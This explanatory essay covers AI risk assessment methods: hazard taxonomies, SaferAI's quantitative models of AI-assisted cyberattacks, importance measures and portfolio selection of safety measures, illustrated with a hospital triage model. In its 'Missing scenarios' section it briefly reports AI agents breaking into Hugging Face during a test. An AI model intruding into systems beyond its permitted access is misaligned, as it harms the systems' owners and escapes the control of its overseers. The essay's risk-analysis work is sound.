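| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Patterns in medical records |
| Affordances | How the system connects with its surroundings | Permission to change the queue without a nurse |
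| Impact domains | Where harm finally occurs | Patients' bodies |

Each category divides further, through five levels in all, down to individual hazards. The project's web page, PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, defines these hazards as potential harms or vulnerabilities, so a list of them would still mix causes with harms. In the next stage, assessors separate the two by tracing pathways forwards from the first three categories and backwards from the impact domains, noting where a risk spreads or grows along the way.

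To find hazards, the assessors imagine one aspect at a time at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. This could miss a harm that arises only when two aspects increase together. For example, a triage model could cause harm by prescribing only if it had both the skill to write prescriptions and permission to send them. Wisakanto and colleagues include a separate analysis of interactions between aspects, which assessors would need to catch such a case.

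Wisakanto and colleagues let the taxonomy's categories overlap because they care more about coverage than about exclusive boundaries. Two aspects can therefore lead to the same scenario, and assessors have to recognise the duplicate before they add anything up.

Likelihood and severity go into coarse bands, each covering roughly an order of magnitude. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework has a ten-level matrix, with severities from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a suggested formula for likelihood:

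P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor puts each of the three factors between 1% and 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That is a reasonable range for a new technology, but it is too wide to rank most pairs of risks.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept this. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to a less important one. Their workbook combines the estimates into a report card, and assessors can regroup the same scenarios for different readers. Regrouping is an advantage over a fixed list because the choice of categories can change a ranking. A good test of the workbook would be to have two teams assess the same AI system and compare their report cards.

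### The case for risk models

AI developers mostly test what their systems can do. Touzet and colleagues argue that a test score is an input to a risk model rather than its result. The triage model, for example, makes the same number of errors at the well-staffed and the understaffed hospital, but those errors do far more harm at the understaffed one.

Touzet and colleagues want scenarios and estimates used together, because people need scenarios to understand how harm comes about and estimates to weigh one risk against another. They also expect the estimates to show at which step AI adds most to a risk and where further research would reduce uncertainty most.

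One team compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events that must not happen. Fixed guarantees are harder to give for AI, because developers train a system's inner workings instead of designing them piece by piece. The comparison is good evidence that mature industries use risk models, but weaker evidence of how much the models improve safety, since those industries also have inspectors, licences and long accident records. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which builds risk models for AI, so the team has an interest in their adoption.

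According to Touzet and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Murray and colleagues list four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If the Code uses "modelling" as Touzet and colleagues do, signatories need both scenarios and estimates of their likelihood and severity. A model that only ranks patients is not general-purpose, so the hospital's supplier would have no such duty under the Code.

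Touzet and colleagues leave open who should check the models and how much risk is acceptable. As one option, they suggest that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

SaferAI has also published a worked example. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, they estimated the expected loss per year in dollars:

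number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They first used past records and expert reviews to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they estimated them again for attackers with AI systems of increasing ability, measured by two public sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. An expert would be asked, in effect, how likely a step is to succeed if attackers have an AI that can solve every task up to a given difficulty.

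The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lay in that range. The estimates covered ten factors at five levels of AI ability, 50 in all. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them individually.

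Because this takes weeks or months, a language model playing five invented experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each one and drew values from the curves many times by computer. Each draw used only one expert's figures, so a pessimist's high figures stayed together. This produced a spread of possible expected losses instead of one number.

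In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. An AI able to solve every test task raised it further. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario.

The size of the increase is much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the experts and the language model gave similar probabilities, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts' predicted increase in total loss could be more than ten times the language model's. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on the language model alone, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

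Two scenarios even showed a lower loss with AI than without it. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But part of the drop came from how it stated its uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers used a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $13 million. The mean is about $2.9 million. If the language model narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million, the mean falls to about $1.1 million. The expected loss drops by more than 60% even though the most likely damage is still $1 million.

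The method also treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although more criminals will probably try an attack that is more likely to succeed. Suppose there are either 100 attackers with a 1% chance of success each or 300 with a 3% chance each, and both cases are equally likely. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5, but multiplying the averages gives 200 × 2% = 4.

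Scenarios can also overlap. One of the nine covers criminals who break into a company and sell the access. Most of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses the access for something like ransomware, which has its own scenarios. Adding up the nine totals could therefore count that damage twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking the models so that the result of one becomes the starting point of another.

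### Importance measures

Engineers can use a finished model to rank parts that overlap. They do this with importance measures, which compare the present risk with the risk if one part behaved differently.

The most common one for fault trees is Fussell–Vesely importance, according to *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024). It is the share of the total risk that involves the failure of a given part. In the hospital's model, this equals the fraction by which risk would fall if the part never failed:

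(R − R₀) / R

where R is the present risk and R₀ the risk when the part always works. A second measure, risk achievement worth, starts from the opposite case. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) describes it in terms of a part that has always failed. Engineers usually state it as the ratio R₁ / R, where R₁ is the risk in that case.

Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 urgent patients need a scan, and would all wait two hours longer if the scanner never worked.

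| Part | Harms if it never fails | Fussell–Vesely importance | Harms if it always fails | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's check | 1.4 | 68% | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| Training data | 2.4 | 45% | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Scanner | 3.0 | 32% | About 42 | About 10 |
| Rest of the model | 3.4 | 23% | – | – |

The importances add up to 168% because a harm that needed both a ranking error and a nurse's acceptance counts in full for both, as with attributable fractions. The ratios in the last column need not add up to any particular total, because each is for a different hypothetical hospital.

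The two measures also rank the parts differently. The scanner ranks third on the first measure because it rarely breaks, but first on the second because so many patients depend on it. The hospital would gain little from a more reliable scanner but would lose a great deal by neglecting the one it has. The training data score 1.0 on the second measure because they are already poor all the time, so assuming failure changes nothing. The last row has no second figure because nurses would soon stop using a model that ranked every urgent patient too low, and the present acceptance rates would no longer apply.

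Importance measures also depend on the choice of categories. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) reports that engineers in 1985 advised analysts to decide how finely to divide the system before calculating anything. If the hospital merges "training data" and "rest of the model" into "ranking errors", the merged part scores 68%, the same as the nurse's check. But the scenario model still contains the paths, so a reader can calculate the merged figure.

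Murray and colleagues instead used Shapley values, which by construction add up to the whole increase. Because their model multiplies its factors, they divided the increase on a logarithmic scale. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the damage per attack, so that the loss grows from 1 to 8. Damage accounts for two of the three doublings, so it is assigned 67% of the increase, and attackers are assigned 33%. If each factor were measured by how much the risk would fall without its rise, the figures would be 75% for damage and 50% for attackers, since undoing the rise in damage would cut the loss from 8 to 2 and undoing the rise in attackers would cut it from 8 to 4.

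### Missing scenarios

The total counts only the paths in the model. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term for outcomes that arise in other ways, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that their model leaves out some paths.

They also chose scenarios partly by how common they had been in the past. Experts had told them that AI might bring new kinds of attacker, such as an AI agent acting on its own. In December 2025, they left such cases out because they expected them to make up only a small part of the risk over the following twelve months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. One intrusion doesn't prove the expectation wrong, since ordinary cybercrime costs far more, but the models could not have ranked this kind of intrusion because none of the nine scenarios includes such an attacker.

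Lists of entries and scenario models both have gaps, but some gaps are easier to find with a scenario model. Suppose the hospital's records show an average of six grave harms a year from late treatment, while the model predicts 4.4. The missing 1.6 must come from errors in the estimates or from paths outside the model, such as lost blood samples. If the hospital enters all 1.6 as a leak, the importance of the nurse's check falls from 68% to 50%, and the unknown paths matter more than the scanner. A list of scores from 1 to 25 can't be checked this way, because the scores don't predict a number of harms to compare with the records.

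This reply works only where there are records. For a disaster that has never happened, the leak is as much a guess as the "other" category Kaplan and Garrick proposed for reactors.

### Invented precision and scarce data

A figure such as 4.4 harms a year looks more certain than it is. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give too much weight to numbers, and they don't claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than verbal ones.

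Analysts usually report a range for an uncertain figure, but the hospital should also check whether the range affects the ranking. Suppose the share of long waits that end in grave harm could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, instead of exactly 4%. The total would then be between 2.2 and 8.8, but the paths would stay in the same order because this share multiplies the harm from every path. Now suppose nurses accept between 20% and 60% of the data-related errors. That path could then cause between 0.8 and 2.4 harms, and it ranks above the scanner only if the true rate is over 35%. The hospital should spend its time measuring the acceptance rate, even though uncertainty about the share of long waits that end in grave harm changes the total more.

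Bad estimates may also go unnoticed. Murray and colleagues tested this by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of experience to draw on.

The lack of data is the most serious of these objections. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concedes that early models of AI risk must rely heavily on expert judgement, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's successful use of it. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because reactor experts can draw on decades of operating experience. Murray and colleagues report that no objective data connect scores on their test tasks with the success of real attacks. Such data are hard to collect because criminals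 publish little and victims often do not disclose attacks.

A model can still make better use of scarce data than a direct guess can. The hospital could easily see one grave harm from ranking errors in one year and six in the next, even if the true average never changed, so one year's count is a poor estimate of that average. But the hospital can count 300 ranking errors a year and the 75 that are accepted, and other hospitals' records can show how often a two-hour delay does lasting damage. Multiplying the number of accepted errors by that rate gives a steadier estimate of the rare harm than counting the harm directly. The method fails when no step on the path to harm is common enough to count.

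The method also handles extreme outcomes poorly. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for a range around the average loss, and acknowledge that this probably understates the risk when a few enormous losses make up much of the total. They recommend modelling such losses separately.

Predictions can at least be checked later. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show none, someone has to revise it. Murray and colleagues caution that AI and crime are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to tell which change caused what. They don't claim that their method works for bias or for effects that build up over time, such as labour-market disruption. The nurses' gradual loss of skill is closer to those cases than to a cyberattack, so the hospital might have to record it alongside the model instead of modelling it as a path.

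## Ranking actions instead of risks

The hospital's scenario model attributes 3.0 grave harms a year to ranking errors and 1.4 to scanner breakdowns, but the larger risk isn't necessarily the better one to spend money on. Suppose extra triage nurses would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 1.5 of the 3.0 harms, while a better scanner maintenance contract would cost $50,000 and prevent 1.0 of the 1.4. The contract would prevent four times as many harms per dollar, although it addresses the smaller risk.

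*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) uses simulations to compare formulas such as "probability × impact" with the best possible choice of measures. The simulated conditions favoured the formulas; for example, no measure changed the effect of another. Even so, the formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction achieved by the best choice for the same cost. Ranking measures by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except at the smallest budgets.

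The hospital example suggests why small budgets are an exception. With $300,000, a hospital that ranks by reduction per dollar buys the contract first and can no longer afford the nurses, so it prevents 1.0 harm instead of 1.5. A budget that covers dozens of measures usually loses much less to unspent money.

Rankings of AI risks have the same limitation as the formulas. The survey of 272 experts did not assess how tractable each risk is, so a funder can't tell from its ranking where money would prevent the most harm.

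### Measures that succeed or fail together

Cox (2009) argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems* that even a list of measures can mislead. He compared two common principles for spending a risk budget. One is to select the set of measures that brings the greatest benefit. The other is to rank the measures and fund them in order until the money runs out. Cox argued that the two principles are inconsistent when the measures' risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, as he believes they often are.

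His example of a benefit to maximize is von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility. The decision maker assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that reflects how desirable it is, and then chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

An invented example shows how the conflict arises. A hospital can afford two of three measures, A, B and C. A and B both depend on a new records system, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each prevents 10 injuries; if not, neither prevents any. C has an independent 50% chance of preventing 9 injuries. The hospital board's utility is the square root of the number of injuries prevented, so each additional injury prevented counts for less.

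| Choice | Injuries prevented (equally likely outcomes) | Average | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 10 or 0 | 5 | 1.58 |
| C alone | 9 or 0 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| A and B | 20 or 0 | 10 | 2.24 |
| A and C | 19, 10, 9 or 0 | 9.5 | 2.63 |

The list puts A and B first, but A and C are the better pair by the board's own standard because they are less likely to fail together. The order A, C, B would give the right answer whether the hospital could afford one measure or two. No method that scores each measure separately can produce that order, because it would give A and B the same score and so could not rank C between them.

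The result depends on the board's utility. Average benefits, like expected losses, add up despite correlation, so a board that wanted only to prevent the most injuries on average would choose A and B, as the list recommends. Correlation alone therefore does not make a list wrong; the decision maker must also care how widely the results could vary, or the measures' benefits must not add up. A board that regards every injury as equally bad may have little reason to care about the variation, unless a year without improvement would end the programme.

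Cox concluded that the scoring systems used for terrorism, environmental hazards, computer vulnerabilities and business risks generally give worse advice than methods that choose a whole set of actions together. How much worse depends on the case. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, used a Bayesian network to find the sets of safety measures that left the least risk at each cost for the airlock system of a nuclear power plant. These sets left considerably less risk than safety measures chosen part by part with importance measures. The study covered only one system, but engineers had already studied that system in detail, so the improvement did not come from replacing a careless analysis.

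### Two good measures that make a poor pair

Benefits can fail to add up even when nothing is uncertain. The following figures are an illustration. As before, uncaught model errors harm 4 of every 100 urgent patients from the poorly represented group. Now suppose that system outages harm 2 others. The hospital is considering three measures that cost the same:

- Retraining the model cuts its errors by 90%, from 10 to 1. Nurses still miss 40% of errors, so 0.4 patients come to harm instead of 4, and retraining prevents 3.6 harms.
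- A second reader, another nurse who reviews each ranking, cuts the share of missed errors by 90%, from 40% to 4%. With 10 errors, that again leaves 0.4 harms and prevents 3.6.
- A backup system prevents the 2 harms from outages.

A hospital that can fund two measures and follows the priority list picks retraining and the second reader. Together they leave 1 × 0.04 = 0.04 harms from model errors, so they prevent 3.96 harms, not the sum of their separate effects, 7.2. The second reader prevents 3.6 harms alone but only 0.36 after retraining, because most of the errors the reader would have caught no longer occur. Retraining and the backup prevent more, 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 harms.

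The hospital could fix the list by rescoring the remaining measures after each choice. Once it has picked retraining, the backup scores 2 and the second reader 0.36, so it picks the backup next. But this procedure fails when some measures work only in combination. Suppose the hospital could prevent the 2 outage harms more cheaply with an alarm that reports an outage and a nurse on call to rank patients by hand. The alarm prevents no harm unless someone responds, and the nurse won't know to respond without the alarm. Each therefore scores zero alone, and the procedure never picks either one.

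The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) likewise argues that, for US defence spending, even a ranking of every candidate activity may not be enough for a good decision, because the activities compete for resources as a set.

### Comparing whole sets

To choose a set of measures, the hospital should list the combinations it can afford, including doing nothing, and use its scenario model to estimate the total harm that would remain under each. Three measures have eight combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so larger problems need a computer search. Mancuso and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm for their problem.

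The estimate must include any new harm the measures cause. Suppose nurses trust the retrained model more and miss 60% of its remaining errors instead of 40%. Suppose also that taking the second reader from the treatment rooms causes delays that harm 0.5 other patients per 100.

| Pair of measures | Harms left, first estimate | Harms left, with the side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and second reader | 2.04 | 2.56 |
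| Retraining and backup | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second reader and backup | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The side effects break the tie between the two best pairs. The hospital should then check whether plausible changes in the inputs would alter the choice. The backup belongs in the best pair unless outages harm fewer than 0.04 patients in 100, one fiftieth of the estimate, so a very rough figure for outages is good enough. The choice is much more sensitive to the effect of retraining. If retraining cuts errors by less than 85% instead of the expected 90%, the second reader and the backup become the best pair.

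A fixed list of projects cannot give the best set at every budget, because someone who works down the list until the money runs out can only add projects as the budget grows. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) calculated the best set of emergency-management projects for the state of Iowa at budgets from $100,000 to $120 million. With $600,000, the best set was Projects 2, 20, 47 and 48. With $700,000, it was Projects 17, 20, 47, 48 and 51, so the larger budget excluded Project 2. Presumably the extra $100,000, plus the money saved on Project 2, paid for two projects that did more good together.

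Project 20 was in the best set at every budget, so Iowa could approve it before deciding how much to spend. The calculation can also inform the choice of budget. To the nearest $10 million, the expected cost of disasters was $4.46 billion with a budget of either $60 million or $120 million, so doubling the budget reduced the expected cost by at most $10 million.

A set of actions can also affect several kinds of harm. If retraining requires staff to read more patients' records, the hospital has to weigh lost privacy against injuries when it compares the two pairs that include the backup. But it can reject retraining plus the second reader without weighing the two harms, because that pair leaves more injuries than retraining plus the backup and protects privacy no better.

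Some assessors set limits instead of minimizing total harm. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) starts from the observation that reducing every risk as far as possible is often too expensive or infeasible. It looks for the least demanding targets that still meet a set of ethical requirements:

Q* = arg max (minⱼ Qⱼ), subject to (1/λ) M Q ≤ C

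Qⱼ is the level of risk j, M records how strongly each risk affects each requirement, C contains the limits and λ scales the result. Suppose two risks affect fairness with weights of 3 and 1, λ is 4 and the limit is 2. The method allows both risks a level of 2. Levels of 1 and 5 would also meet the limit, but the method rejects them because the lower level is only 1. The method replaces some trial and error, but its formula has no term for the cost of each reduction. If the second risk were very expensive to reduce, the hospital might prefer levels of 1 and 5.

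### How to present the options

People find it difficult to judge measures one at a time when their benefits can't simply be added together. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks to humanity's survival. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Suppose the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%, despite the much larger increase in percentage points.

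On average, the study's 2,072 participants divided the money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues therefore suggest showing decision makers complete allocations instead of separate options, and labelling each allocation with its effect on the overall risk. The hospital's table of pairs does this.

In a discussion of the study, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect is modest when every risk is small. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. For risks of that size, adding up the reductions is a reasonable approximation if the measures don't overlap.

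### What to study first

The hospital may be able to find out how well retraining works before it decides. The *value of information* is the improvement it can expect from learning something before it chooses:

VOI = minₐ E[H(a, θ)] − E[minₐ H(a, θ)]

In this formula, a is a set of measures, θ is the unknown fact and H is the remaining harm. The first term is the expected harm if the hospital chooses now. The second is the expected harm if it learns θ first and then picks the best set of measures.

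Suppose there is an 80% chance that retraining cuts errors by 95% and a 20% chance that it cuts them by only 70%. The average is still 90%. Retraining and the backup leave 0.3 harms in the good case and 1.8 in the bad one, or 0.60 on average. The second reader and the backup leave 0.90 in both. A hospital that knew the answer would retrain the model in the good case and use the second reader in the bad one:

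(0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.42

The information is worth 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18 harms per 100 patients. A real test would be worth at most that much, because testing the retrained model on past records could give the wrong answer.

Waiting for the result can also lead to harm. The backup belongs to both of the leading pairs, so the hospital can install it immediately. But if the test delays the choice between retraining and the second reader while 100 patients pass through, those patients suffer 3.4 harms that retraining would have prevented. Even a perfect test is then worthwhile only if the decision will affect at least about 1,900 later patients.

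A study of outages would be worth almost nothing, because hardly any plausible result would change which action the hospital chooses. The hospital might still learn whether outages or model errors are the larger risk. If it commissioned studies to improve its ranking of risks, it could spend money on a question that doesn't affect what it does.

### When a ranking of risks is still needed

Measures to reduce risk have to be identified before they can be compared, and a ranking of risks helps to decide where to look for them. The EPA's first comparison of environmental problems served this purpose. According to Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, it found that the agency's resources followed public perception rather than going primarily to the risks its staff considered largest. That result was a reason to search for better measures against the neglected risks, but it did not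 establish that moving money to them would prevent more harm.

Boards and regulators also need to know which risks an organisation faces, whatever it plans to do about them. If a report listed only the approved measures, the hospital's board would not know which risks the hospital had decided to accept. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) covers both how to prioritise risks by their possible effect on an organisation's objectives and how to choose treatments for them.

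Another reason to list risks is to give each one an owner. Even with retraining and the backup in place, 0.6 patients in 100 come to harm, and someone has to be responsible for watching whether that number grows.

The main objection to ranking actions is that a risk without a known remedy disappears from the comparison. Suppose 3 more patients in 100 come to harm for a reason nobody can do anything about. Every set of measures then leaves 3 more harms, so the best set stays the same. A table of harms prevented would not change either, so it would hide the largest remaining problem. The hospital should therefore report the harms left, which would rise from 0.6 to 3.6 for the best pair, and name their causes.

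A ranking of actions can also include research. If a study has a 10% chance of finding a way to prevent 2 of the 3 harms, its expected benefit is 0.2 harms prevented per 100 patients, which the hospital can compare with the benefit of spending the money on something else. If nobody can estimate that chance, as may happen with a new kind of risk, ranking risks by size is probably the best guide to which ones deserve research.

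Some risks seem to have no remedy only because the analyst assumes the system must stay in use. The hospital can always switch the model off. If nurses working alone would rank patients badly enough to harm 5 in 100, switching it off would be better than the present situation, in which model errors and outages harm 6, but far worse than retraining the model and buying the backup.
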